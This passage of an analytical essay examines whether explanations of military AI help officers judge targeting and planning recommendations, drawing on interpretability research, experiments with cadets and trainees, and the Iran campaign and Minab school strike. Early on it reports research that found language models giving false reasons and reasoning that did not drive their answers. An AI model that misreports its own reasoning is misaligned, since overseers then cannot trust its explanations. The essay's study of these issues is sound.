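Here $h$ is the list of activations. A high score in a new case suggests that the model is following a hint again. Another technique, the logit lens, applies the network's final step to an earlier layer to see which words the model would produce if it stopped there. Both techniques find only correlations. To establish a cause, researchers change some of the activations, or replace part of the model's input or reasoning, and see whether the answer changes.

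By late 2026 these methods had produced some useful results. Young cites Boppana and colleagues, who used probes to show that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that has little effect. In the river example, a probe might show that the model had settled on the southern bridge before it wrote three paragraphs comparing its two options. Hao and colleagues found that patterns linked to flattery and deception were strongly active while models gave false reasons for leaving out Einstein. Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens to follow hints through the layers of models that never mentioned those hints.

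None of these experiments involved military plans, and a headquarters that wanted to use the methods would first need access to the model's internals. Hao and colleagues excluded commercial closed models because outsiders can't see their full reasoning or activations. An army would have to use a model whose weights it holds or pay the supplier to do the work. It would also have to retest its probes on every new model, which would be difficult if new versions arrive within 30 days of release, as Hegseth ordered.

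Probes can also respond to the wrong thing. One that detects deception might give the river plan a high score because the plan deceives the enemy. Engineers would have to test the probe on many honest explanations of deceptive plans before anyone could rely on it, and the commander would still get only another score from 0 to 1. For now, these methods are much more useful to the people who test a model before an army adopts it than to the officers who use it.

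### The methods compared

The reading times below are rough estimates for the river plan. The range for full written reasoning is based on Young's 12 models, whose typical reasoning on one multiple-choice question ranged from about 600 to 2,900 words.

| Method | What the commander gets | Time needed to read it | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split rewards | Predicted ground, losses and time for each option | Under a minute | Whether the simulator's predictions are right, and how much the outcomes vary around the average |
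| Replay beside an alternative | Two recordings that show where the plans diverge | 2 to 5 minutes | Whether the enemy would react as he does in the simulator, and whether the alternative got a fair trial |
| Critical moments | A few clips of the most important decisions | 1 to 3 minutes | Dangers that the simulator omits |
| Simple rules fitted to the policy | A short list of conditions and actions | About a minute | Cases where the agent departs from the rules, and simulator errors |
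| Written justification from a language model | A short argument for the plan | Under a minute | Whether the argument is true, and whether it drove the choice |
| Full written reasoning | The text the model wrote before its answer | 3 to 12 minutes or more | Influences that the text omits |
| Activation probe | A score for one property, such as reliance on a hint | Seconds, after days or weeks of work by specialists | Whether the probe works on military plans and on the current version of the model |

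## How explanations change the decisions of military personnel

An explanation that describes a model correctly is still useful only if it helps the officer who reads it make better decisions. Researchers measure three things. *Trust* is how much confidence people say they have in a system, usually in a questionnaire. *Reliance* is how often they follow its advice. *Accuracy* is how often their final decisions are right. An explanation can increase trust and reliance without helping people tell good advice from bad.

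### When more agreement looks like better judgement

Suppose a system identifies 100 buildings as headquarters and is right about 80 of them. Without an explanation, officers approve 70 percent of the correct identifications and 40 percent of the wrong ones. A merely persuasive explanation leads them to approve more of both, while one that contains something they can check leads them to approve more of the correct identifications and fewer of the wrong ones.

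| | Correct nominations approved (of 80) | Wrong nominations approved (of 20) | Total approved | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 8 | 64 | 68 |
| Persuasive explanation | 64 | 10 | 74 | 74 |
| Checkable explanation | 64 | 4 | 68 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation raises accuracy from 68 to 74 percent, although the officers are no better at telling a headquarters from a farm and approve two more strikes on the wrong building. Accuracy rises only because the system is usually right. If $a$ is the share of nominations that are correct, and an explanation changes the approval rate for correct ones by $\Delta r$ and for wrong ones by $\Delta w$, then

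$$\text{change in accuracy} = a\,\Delta r - (1-a)\,\Delta w$$

A persuasive explanation that makes people 10 percentage points more likely to follow both right and wrong advice adds 6 points to their accuracy if the system is right 80 percent of the time, but subtracts 2 if it is right only 40 percent of the time. Experiments therefore need to report responses to right and wrong advice separately so that readers can tell whether the explanation tested was of this kind.

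### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare*, by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. The researchers built a close replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they wanted to know whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective or prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations.

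Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that study participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky doesn't give the size of the gap, and he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

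The researchers call the gap algorithm aversion, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose a correct strike brings a benefit $B$ and a mistaken one does harm $C$. Approving the strike makes sense only if the probability $p$ that the target is correct satisfies

$$pB > (1-p)C \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

$p$ must exceed 0.8 if a mistake would do four times as much harm as a correct strike does good, and 0.9 if it would do nine times as much. An officer who thinks human analysts are right 92 percent of the time and the system 85 percent would approve nominations from both at the 0.8 threshold, but only the human ones at 0.9. She would show the same pattern as the Israeli participants, and whether she was biased would depend on whether 85 percent was a fair estimate. Her caution would be sensible if nobody had shown her a good test record for the system.

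It is also unclear what the extra details did. Suppose the officers in the table approve 74 of every 100 nominations from human analysts. The persuasive explanation raises approval of the system's nominations from 64 to 74, which closes the gap between the two. The checkable explanation raises approval only to 68, leaving most of the gap, although it produces better decisions and fewer wrongful strikes. A closed gap is therefore poor evidence of better judgement. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's recommendations. That is encouraging, but people can think carefully about a recommendation and still get it wrong.

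More approvals can do harm even if every target is lawful. Shereshevsky points out that the law of war permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require them, and that armed forces often leave lawful targets alone. He contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets a year with a system that generates 50 a day. At 50 targets a day, raising the approval rate by 10 percentage points would add five strikes a day, or about 1,800 a year.

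A reader's summary on Schneier on Security says that the scenarios in the study's second experiment included three points of source data. If so, the details that made people more willing to act seem to have been the observations behind the nomination, which ordinary record-keeping can supply, rather than an account of how the model weighed them, such as a heat map. Another reader objected that an analyst who sees some of the inputs can't tell whether the system has left out others. Three sources that support a strike would look just as convincing if the system had left out a fourth that contradicted them.

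The first reader also noted that approval was higher among men, political conservatives and participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy. Explaining the model does not reduce a desire for revenge, and it might give a vengeful officer a respectable reason for a strike he already wanted.

The results seem to conflict with reports that Israeli officers in Gaza sometimes approved a machine's nominations in as little as 20 seconds. Participants in a study may be more careful when they know that researchers will examine their answers. Standard procedures can also direct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, as Kahn and colleagues note. An officer who follows such a procedure will approve bad nominations even if she has no bias towards machines.

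### West Point cadets and wrong advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin used a task with correct answers, so they could measure whether advice made people more or less accurate. In May 2025 they asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

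Each person practised on five aircraft with no time limit and then identified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could then change that answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still undergoing testing. They also randomised whether the advice was correct.

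On the easier aircraft, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the AI gave advice in 516 trials with cadets and 1,592 with civilians. The researchers counted two kinds of error:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

These percentages appear to be shares of all easy trials with AI advice, but the advice was wrong in only about half of those trials. When the researchers analyzed the wrong-advice trials separately, they estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent. The cadets still did much better, but they followed wrong advice about one time in 12 rather than one time in 26.

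The 229 rejections in the second row are a bigger problem. If the AI was right in about half of the 516 trials, or 258, then cadets turned down nearly nine out of ten pieces of good advice. Much more likely, in most of these cases the cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The counts therefore don't establish Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that people rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

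Because the researchers randomised the advice, it was no more accurate than chance, and anyone who ignored it would have done no worse on average. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether people resist bad advice than of whether they make good use of a reliable system.

Descriptions of testing influenced the cadets more than the civilians. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when it was still being tested. Civilians switched about equally often in both cases, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. (The paper's descriptive tables show about twice as much switching overall, so the comparisons are safer than the exact rates.)

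This supports the case for giving officers a record of how a system performed in tests, since even one sentence about testing changed the cadets' decisions. But that sentence gave them no accurate information about the advice, because the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets responded sensibly to the claim but could not check it, so a supplier's exaggerated claim would presumably have influenced them just as much.

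In the experiment, stated trust in AI was also a poor guide to behaviour. Cadets and civilians reported similar trust, scoring 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. Individual trust scores did not significantly predict who would follow it either.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better results, but they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77 percent of the practice aircraft. The civilians identified 52 percent, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser. The difference in results remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. But cadets may differ from civilians in other ways, and the two surveys were three years apart, a period when AI changed rapidly.

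### What senior officers say they trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them aged between 36 and 55. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army uses in a large war, and rated their trust in it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the descriptions, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, to estimate how much each affected trust.

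Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect on trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest level of casualties lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Maximum precision raised it by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with keeping some human control. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" for strike systems that leave no human to hold accountable.

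These officers, like the Israeli participants, became warier as the expected harm to civilians rose. But every scenario involved AI, so the survey can't show whether they would have reacted differently to a human plan that killed as many people. The results suggest that performance matters to them, but explanations weren't among the nine features, so we can't tell whether officers would accept lower precision in return for an explanation. The survey also can't show how they would act on a real recommendation, and Lushenko notes that it doesn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis.

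Soldiers in danger may apply different standards from officers in a classroom. Brookings' *Trust but verify* cites a 2017 article by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, who found that soldiers trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when ground forces were under fire.

### Australian trainees who seemed to ignore the labels

Advice can also have no influence on people. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In one series, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, and in the other, a person walked past with a gun or a phone. The trainees could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders required them to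 identify hostile intent first.

Some clips had labels like those image-recognition software produces, correct in some clips and wrong in others. Neither correct nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to whether trainees made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that trainees preferred what they could see for themselves, and that they may have ignored the labels because the researchers had warned them that labels might be wrong.

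The trainees could have used some help. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which the estimates for the sharper cabin clips were 0.84 for an average clip, plus 1.72 if the person carried a rifle or minus 1.72 if it was a camera. If this is the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, the chances of a right decision were

$$\text{rifle: } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.84+1.72)}} \approx 0.93 \qquad \text{camera: } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.84-1.72)}} \approx 0.29$$

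Trainees therefore shot the person with the camera about 70% of the time. An accurate "camera" label could have prevented many of those mistakes if the trainees had trusted it. In the other series they were nearly always right, so even perfect labels could hardly have improved their decisions.

The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. For those same clips, the estimated effect of a correct label was zero, with a standard error of 0.21. With the camera, that is compatible with about 22 to 38 percent of decisions being right. Labels also aren't explanations, because they only state a conclusion. The researchers didn't test whether trainees would have paid more attention if the software had enlarged the object and marked the lens.

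### Research outside the armed forces

There is much more evidence about civilians, and it gives little support to the idea that explanations generally help people judge advice better. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported experiments in which people judged the sentiment of reviews or answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, like the persuasive explanation in the table.

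A 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which Lushenko cites, pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to that result. This is an average over many tasks, so some explanations may still help, but an army shouldn't assume that adding one will improve its decisions.

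According to Kahn and colleagues' summary of a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, the most effective designs for reducing automation bias lead people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. Simple ones are easy to accept without thinking, and demanding ones leave people with too little attention to check the advice.

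One way to make people engage is to have them answer first, as the cadets did. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such designs, including one that showed the AI's advice only after people had made their own decision. The designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but people rated the most helpful designs worst. An army that chose software by officers' ratings could easily pick the version that makes them least careful.

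DARPA's explainable AI programme had somewhat better results, mainly on hard tasks and when the AI was wrong. Those results would be consistent with Bansal's if explanations help only when they make errors easier to find.

### When checking is easier than starting again

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested that idea in 2023 with 731 people and a set of mazes. A simulated AI told participants which exit was correct, and in some versions it also highlighted the route. In a simple maze, people could find the exit themselves, so the highlighted route made little difference. In a difficult maze, checking whether the route crossed a wall was much quicker than solving the maze, and people who saw the route accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. The benefit shrank when the explanation was harder to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more money for being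 right.

An explanation helps a military officer if it directs her to a claim she can check with much less work than the original task. Searching 500 square kilometres of satellite images for a headquarters might take an analyst days, but checking whether the "antenna" on one roof is a washing-line pole takes seconds. Admiral Crowe's proposal to display "ascending" or "descending" on the Vincennes would have worked because the captain could easily have compared what a sailor was shouting with what the radar had measured.

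A bar chart that divides the credit among 20 kinds of evidence is much less useful. To verify it, an officer would have to examine all 20, which is about as much work as assessing the building from scratch. She will probably look at the longest bar, decide it seems sensible, and approve.

An easy check still catches only errors that it can expose. Suppose 20 nominations are wrong. In 12 cases the network has mistaken something else for an antenna, and in the other eight there is a real antenna, but it belongs to a clinic. Without explanations, officers approve half of each group, or ten in all. With explanations that point to the antenna, they look at the roof and approve only two of the first group. But the real antennas reassure them, so they approve seven of the second. The total falls only from ten to nine:

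$$12 \times \tfrac{1}{6} + 8 \times \tfrac{7}{8} = 9$$

If the enemy starts putting real antennas on ordinary buildings, the mix of errors changes. With four errors of the first kind and 16 of the second, officers would approve about 15 wrong nominations with the explanations and still ten without them. An explanation that worked well in testing can therefore become harmful when an enemy learns what it points to. Officers would do better if the screen also showed evidence against the nomination, such as a clinic's entry on the map.

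When an AI recommends a plan, an officer needs the explanation to include an assumption that one of her colleagues can judge, such as that the enemy reserve will drive north. If the explanation is only that the plan minimises expected losses, the staff would have to rerun the battle in a simulator to check it.

### What the experiments have not measured

None of these experiments gave serving commanders explanations of different quality and then counted how often they accepted right and wrong recommendations. *Black Box Warfare* varied the information but reported approval rather than accuracy. The West Point and Australian experiments scored decisions but included no explanations. Lushenko surveyed senior officers but measured only what they said. The participants in these studies were not exhausted from days of fighting, and their decisions could not kill anyone.

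Most participants also used the advice only briefly. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, while a staff officer might use the same system every day for months, and her habits could change a good deal in that time. According to Defense One (2026), researchers at Wharton found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results. An older review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Cadets whose adviser had been right 99 times in a row might have followed the next wrong answer much more often than 8 percent of the time.

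People can also fail to act because a system gave no warning. A battery crew that stops watching the sky because its software usually spots drones will miss any drone the software fails to detect. The West Point experiment couldn't detect this kind of error, because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying teams as well, since officers seldom decide alone. The captain of the USS Sides had judged the Iranian aircraft to be no threat but assumed the crew of the Vincennes knew better.

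It would take a large experiment to fill these gaps under realistic conditions. Suppose officers accept 20 percent of wrong recommendations without an explanation and 10 percent with one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 200 wrong recommendations in each group:

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.9}{(0.2-0.1)^2} \approx 196$$

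If the system is wrong only 5 percent of the time, a study would need nearly 4,000 recommendations per group, and more if the same few officers make many of the decisions. Researchers could reduce the number by making half of the recommendations wrong, as at West Point, but officers who noticed would be much more suspicious of the system than they would be of a good one.

An army could collect this evidence during routine exercises by occasionally inserting a false nomination. Airport security already uses a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Staff would see explanations with only some nominations, and over a year the army would learn whether the explanations helped staff catch more of the false ones.

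## How much time an explanation costs and when it is worth it

Reading even a good explanation takes time, and a rocket launcher can move while an officer reads. But software that drafts a plan in seconds also saves time, and an army can use some of that time to check the plan.

### How much time the software saves

The best-known measurement comes from the 18th Airborne Corps. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 about 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison shows a saving in staff, but not how long each decision took or how many of the targets were correct, and the two groups worked 19 years apart on different targets. In an earlier study of the corps, Probasco reported a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

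In a 2025 series of trials called DASH, the US Air Force compared how quickly companies' software and human battle managers drew up courses of action for simulated problems. That September, a general involved in the trials said the software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people had taken about 16 minutes to produce three, but some of the software's plans weren't fully workable. The Air Force later rated 97 percent of the best program's plans as workable, compared with 48 percent of the plans that people made in about 19 minutes. An army that buys an average program should expect a lower rate than 97 percent, and workable plans can still be bad.

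These results weaken the claim that there is no time to check the software's plans. If the software drafts a plan in eight seconds and an officer examines it for five minutes, the headquarters finishes almost 14 minutes sooner than if its staff had spent 19 minutes drafting one. But examining all ten of the software's plans this way takes 50 minutes, longer than drafting one by hand. Asking the software for fewer plans may therefore save more time than shortening the explanations.

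Some decisions leave plenty of time for an explanation. American air forces plan their daily sorties in a cycle that begins 72 hours ahead, in which staff choose targets, match weapons and aircraft to them, and send out the orders. A ten-minute explanation would take up about 0.2 percent of that time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could shorten the cycle a great deal, but they say the main obstacle is getting data that small units keep in slides and spreadsheets. Even if the cycle shrank to 12 hours, ten minutes would be less than 2 percent of it. But a day's orders can cover hundreds of targets, so a shortage of staff to review the explanations may be a much bigger problem than the length of the cycle.

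### The war with Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

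On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, wrote that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, but that AI could turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". None of these figures measures how long a person spent on each target, how many targets were wrong, or how much Claude contributed compared with Maven's older software.

American forces may not be able to use much of what they learned about Claude's mistakes. The Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of the model. By September the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. An officer who had spent 38 days learning when to doubt Claude would have to start again with its replacement.

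The campaign's speed came up in Congress on 16 September, when witnesses warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it, according to Oliverio. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the notice for a hearing held that day, lists five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university. None represented Central Command or a software supplier. The warning is therefore an informed argument about how speed affects human control, but it still needs figures on how long American officers took.

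### Old data, haste and opacity at Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. Many people suspected that AI was involved in the strike.

The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, in a building that had once been part of the base. Satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016. In March *The New York Times* reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. People briefed on the inquiry said that officers at Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Sources also told the Washington Post (2026) that the cause was probably an intelligence error.

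These are leaked preliminary findings. President Trump has denied that the United States was responsible. Cooper told Congress in May that a fuller investigation was nearly complete, but lawmakers were still demanding its findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

Three different failures could have led to this strike, and each would need a different remedy.

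The evidence is strongest for old data as the cause of the Iran school strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed human error. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan also concludes that outdated intelligence was the more likely cause. According to The Decoder, the military missed a note that identified the building as a school. If so, part of the problem was that correct information never reached the people choosing targets.

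Old data has caused such mistakes without modern AI. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 partly because databases still listed it at its old address, so a check for protected buildings missed it. A Lawfare article argues that the presence of AI in the targeting process isn't the real problem at Minab. It cites a similar case, a 2021 strike in Afghanistan in which American forces misidentified their targets and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

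Haste may have contributed, but the reported findings don't show that it did. The building had been separate from the base for about ten years, so there was time to check it before the war. Reuters found that the school had a website with photographs of its pupils and an entry in a local business directory, and that satellite images showed playground markings. An analyst could have found some of this in minutes. With 1,000 targets in a day, staff may not have had time to look, or they may have had time but trusted the database. An inquiry could settle this by finding out when somebody last reviewed the target and for how long.

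The case against opacity is even weaker. Suppose Maven had ranked the building highly, which isn't in the leaked findings, and had explained the ranking with perfect accuracy. The explanation would have been that the building belonged to a Revolutionary Guard base. If true, that is a good reason to attack, so an officer who read it might well have felt more confident. She needed to know where the label came from and how old it was, which ordinary record-keeping can show.

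Speed makes old data more dangerous because people have less chance to learn from one mistake before they make the next. If one entry in 500 is out of date, a staff that takes 100 targets a day from the database will attack a wrong one about every five days, which may leave enough time to find the fault before the second mistake. At 1,000 targets a day, the error rate is the same, but the staff will attack about two wrong targets on the first day.

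Software could also have helped prevent the mistake. Some targeting experts want software to automatically compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. The comparison takes seconds. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. An army will find it harder to claim that a check wasn't feasible if the check is easy.

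### Twenty-second approvals and long meetings

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system used in Gaza that scored people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target. Officers said they mainly checked whether the person was male, although they believed the system was wrong about one time in ten.

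The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack, and that military rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Both sides could be partly right, since officers under pressure can skip a check that the rules require. A short final approval can also be reasonable if somebody else has already spent an hour on the evidence. Comparing the system's logs with the analysts' files would resolve the dispute, but neither is public. If the check on a person's sex was the only one, though, it could have caught very few errors, because most of the people wrongly listed would also have been men.

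Senior leaders may behave differently. In 2024 Christopher Chivvis and Jennifer Kavanagh of the Carnegie Endowment described an exercise in which former officials and other experts handled an imagined crisis over Taiwan with advice from AI. They found that AI could speed up a decision but could also slow it down, because participants had more information to absorb and wanted to know how the system had arrived at its advice before they relied on it.

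This was a single exercise without a comparison group, so it can't show how many minutes the questions would add. But it does show that reading times leave out part of the delay. A leader who doesn't know what a training set is needs to be taught that as well as given the explanation, and in a crisis everyone else at the table has to wait. The delay might still have been worthwhile, because a president deciding whether to risk a war with China has more reason to ask questions than a battery commander with a drone overhead.

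### A break-even rule

A check is worth making if it prevents more harm by catching bad advice than it causes by delaying decisions and leading people to reject good advice.

Let $e$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, $c$ the share of those errors that the check catches, and $H$ the harm from acting on a wrong one. Let $f$ be the share of sound recommendations that people wrongly reject because of the check, and $L$ the loss each time. If each minute of delay costs $d$, a check that takes $t$ minutes is worth making when

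$$e\,c\,H > (1-e)\,f\,L + d\,t$$

Suppose 5 percent of recommendations are wrong and an explanation lets staff catch 60 percent of the errors, each of which would have done 100 units of harm. The staff also reject 4 percent of the sound recommendations, at a loss of 10 units each. Before counting delay, the average gain per recommendation is

$$0.05 \times 0.6 \times 100 - 0.95 \times 0.04 \times 10 = 3 - 0.38 = 2.62$$

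If the target is a bunker and each minute of delay means a loss of 0.1 unit, it is worth spending up to 26 minutes reading the explanation. The limit drops to about half a minute if the target is a launcher about to fire and each minute means a loss of 5 units.

If a poor explanation helps staff catch only 10 percent of the errors, the gain falls to $0.5 - 0.38 = 0.12$ units. Even for the bunker, that justifies a delay of only about one minute. Below a catch rate of 7.6 percent, the explanation does more harm than good even if it takes no time, because staff lose more by rejecting good advice than they gain by catching errors. Experiments on whether explanations help people judge advice therefore matter as much to this calculation as measurements of how long explanations take.

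The system's error rate matters too. These are the longest worthwhile checks if the explanation catches 60 percent of errors and the other figures stay the same:

| Recommendations that are wrong | Bunker (0.1 unit a minute) | Launcher (5 units a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 5% | 26 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 10% | 56 minutes | 68 seconds |

A commander with no test record doesn't know which row of the table applies. If she assumes an error rate of 1 percent when the true rate is 10 percent, she will spend two minutes on bunkers that warrant almost an hour. If one nomination in ten was wrong in Gaza, as the officers believed, the table implies that 20 seconds was far too short for any target that wasn't about to escape or attack.

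The rule should count only errors that staff wouldn't have caught without the explanation. Suppose drone footage already exposes half of the wrong nominations, and an explanation raises the total to 60 percent. The rule should count only the extra 10 percentage points as the explanation's benefit. If the explanation also leads staff to reject another 4 percent of the sound nominations, it justifies a delay of about one minute, even though the footage and the explanation together look like an excellent check.

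The harm from delay rarely grows at a steady rate. A crew facing an incoming missile may be able to wait one minute without harm but lose the whole base if they wait two, so they need a deadline rather than an average rate of harm. In the air tasking cycle, by contrast, a check takes only staff time as long as it ends before the orders go out.

Someone also has to decide how many units to assign to each outcome. Setting a wrongful strike at 100 and a missed opportunity at 10 is the kind of trade-off that commanders object to when it is hidden in a model's weights. The law limits the choice too, so an army can't set the harm to civilians at 5 units and conclude that it needn't verify its targets. The rule is most useful for choosing between lawful ways to use scarce time.

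### How many minutes each target gets

An army can have hours before a strike and still have only minutes for each target. Suppose it has 1,000 targets to review in a day and 20 reviewers, who work around the clock without a break. Each target gets

$$\frac{20 \times 24 \times 60}{1{,}000} \approx 29 \text{ minutes}$$

That is slightly more than the 26 minutes for which the good explanation was worth reading, but it assumes that all 20 people work 24 hours without a break. On eight-hour shifts, they would have less than ten minutes for each target. Kane and Chaudhry cite a claim from Manson's history of Maven that the program has since raised the pace to 5,000 targets in a single day. At that pace, the same 20 people on eight-hour shifts would have just under two minutes for each.

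These sums use the corps's 20 people as an example, and Central Command may have had many more. It may also have prepared many of its first 1,000 targets well before the war, giving its staff far longer than a day. But the sums show that using AI doesn't force an army to approve targets in 20 seconds. At that speed, one officer could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours. An army that approves targets so quickly has either assigned very few people to the job or decided that longer checks aren't worth the delay.

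AI could save enough staff to allow more time for checking its recommendations. An army that needs 20 people where it once needed 2,000 could add 60 reviewers, spend four times as long on each target and still use 96 percent fewer people than before. However, it would need to train those reviewers, and people who can tell a school from a barracks are harder to find than software.

### Explaining before the fight

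Staff can do much of the work of understanding a system before a battle. When they rehearse with a planning program, they can ask for an explanation every time, rerun the battle with a different enemy, and learn which assumptions usually determine the plan. If 20 people rehearse for ten hours and later use the program on 1,000 targets, the rehearsal takes 12 minutes of staff time per target, at a point when delay does almost no harm. A leader could also ask her basic questions about AI during rehearsals rather than during a crisis over Taiwan.

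The staff give up knowledge of the particular case. They may learn that the program tends to overrate buildings with antennas, but not whether it has overrated this one. Much of the ten hours may also be wasted if a new model arrives a week before the fighting.

Commanders can also agree in advance on which recommendations they will accept without an explanation. A brigade might let its staff act on unexplained detections of tanks in open desert, but require a person to examine any building, any target within 500 metres of a school, and any target whose record nobody has checked in the past month. Software can apply such limits in less than a second. The last limit might have stopped the Minab strike, provided the database accurately recorded when somebody had last checked each entry.

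Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that allied governments should decide now which judgements must stay with people. He points out that under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike may still anger a country whose help the force needs to end the war. A limit on the type of target can't settle whether the force should strike, because the answer may change as events change.

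Fixed limits will block some sound attacks, and an enemy who works out the 500-metre rule can park his launchers beside a school. The limits can also be wrong for the conditions, as the rules for Patriot's automatic mode were when many friendly aircraft were flying over Iraq. Someone must have the authority to change the limits quickly, and a second person should have to approve the change.

### Explaining only some recommendations

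During combat, officers can save time by asking for an explanation only when they need one. Twenty reviewers on eight-hour shifts have a total of 9,600 minutes to review 1,000 targets. If they spend five minutes on each of 900 straightforward targets, they have 51 minutes for each of the other 100, compared with 9.6 minutes per target if they divide the time evenly.

This works only if the right 100 get the extra time. People tend to ask questions when something looks odd, and a building that the database lists as part of a naval base doesn't look odd. Officers who ask only when they have doubts will therefore miss the most convincing errors. An automatic trigger, such as a mismatch with a public map, would help if it uses information that the original recommendation didn't.

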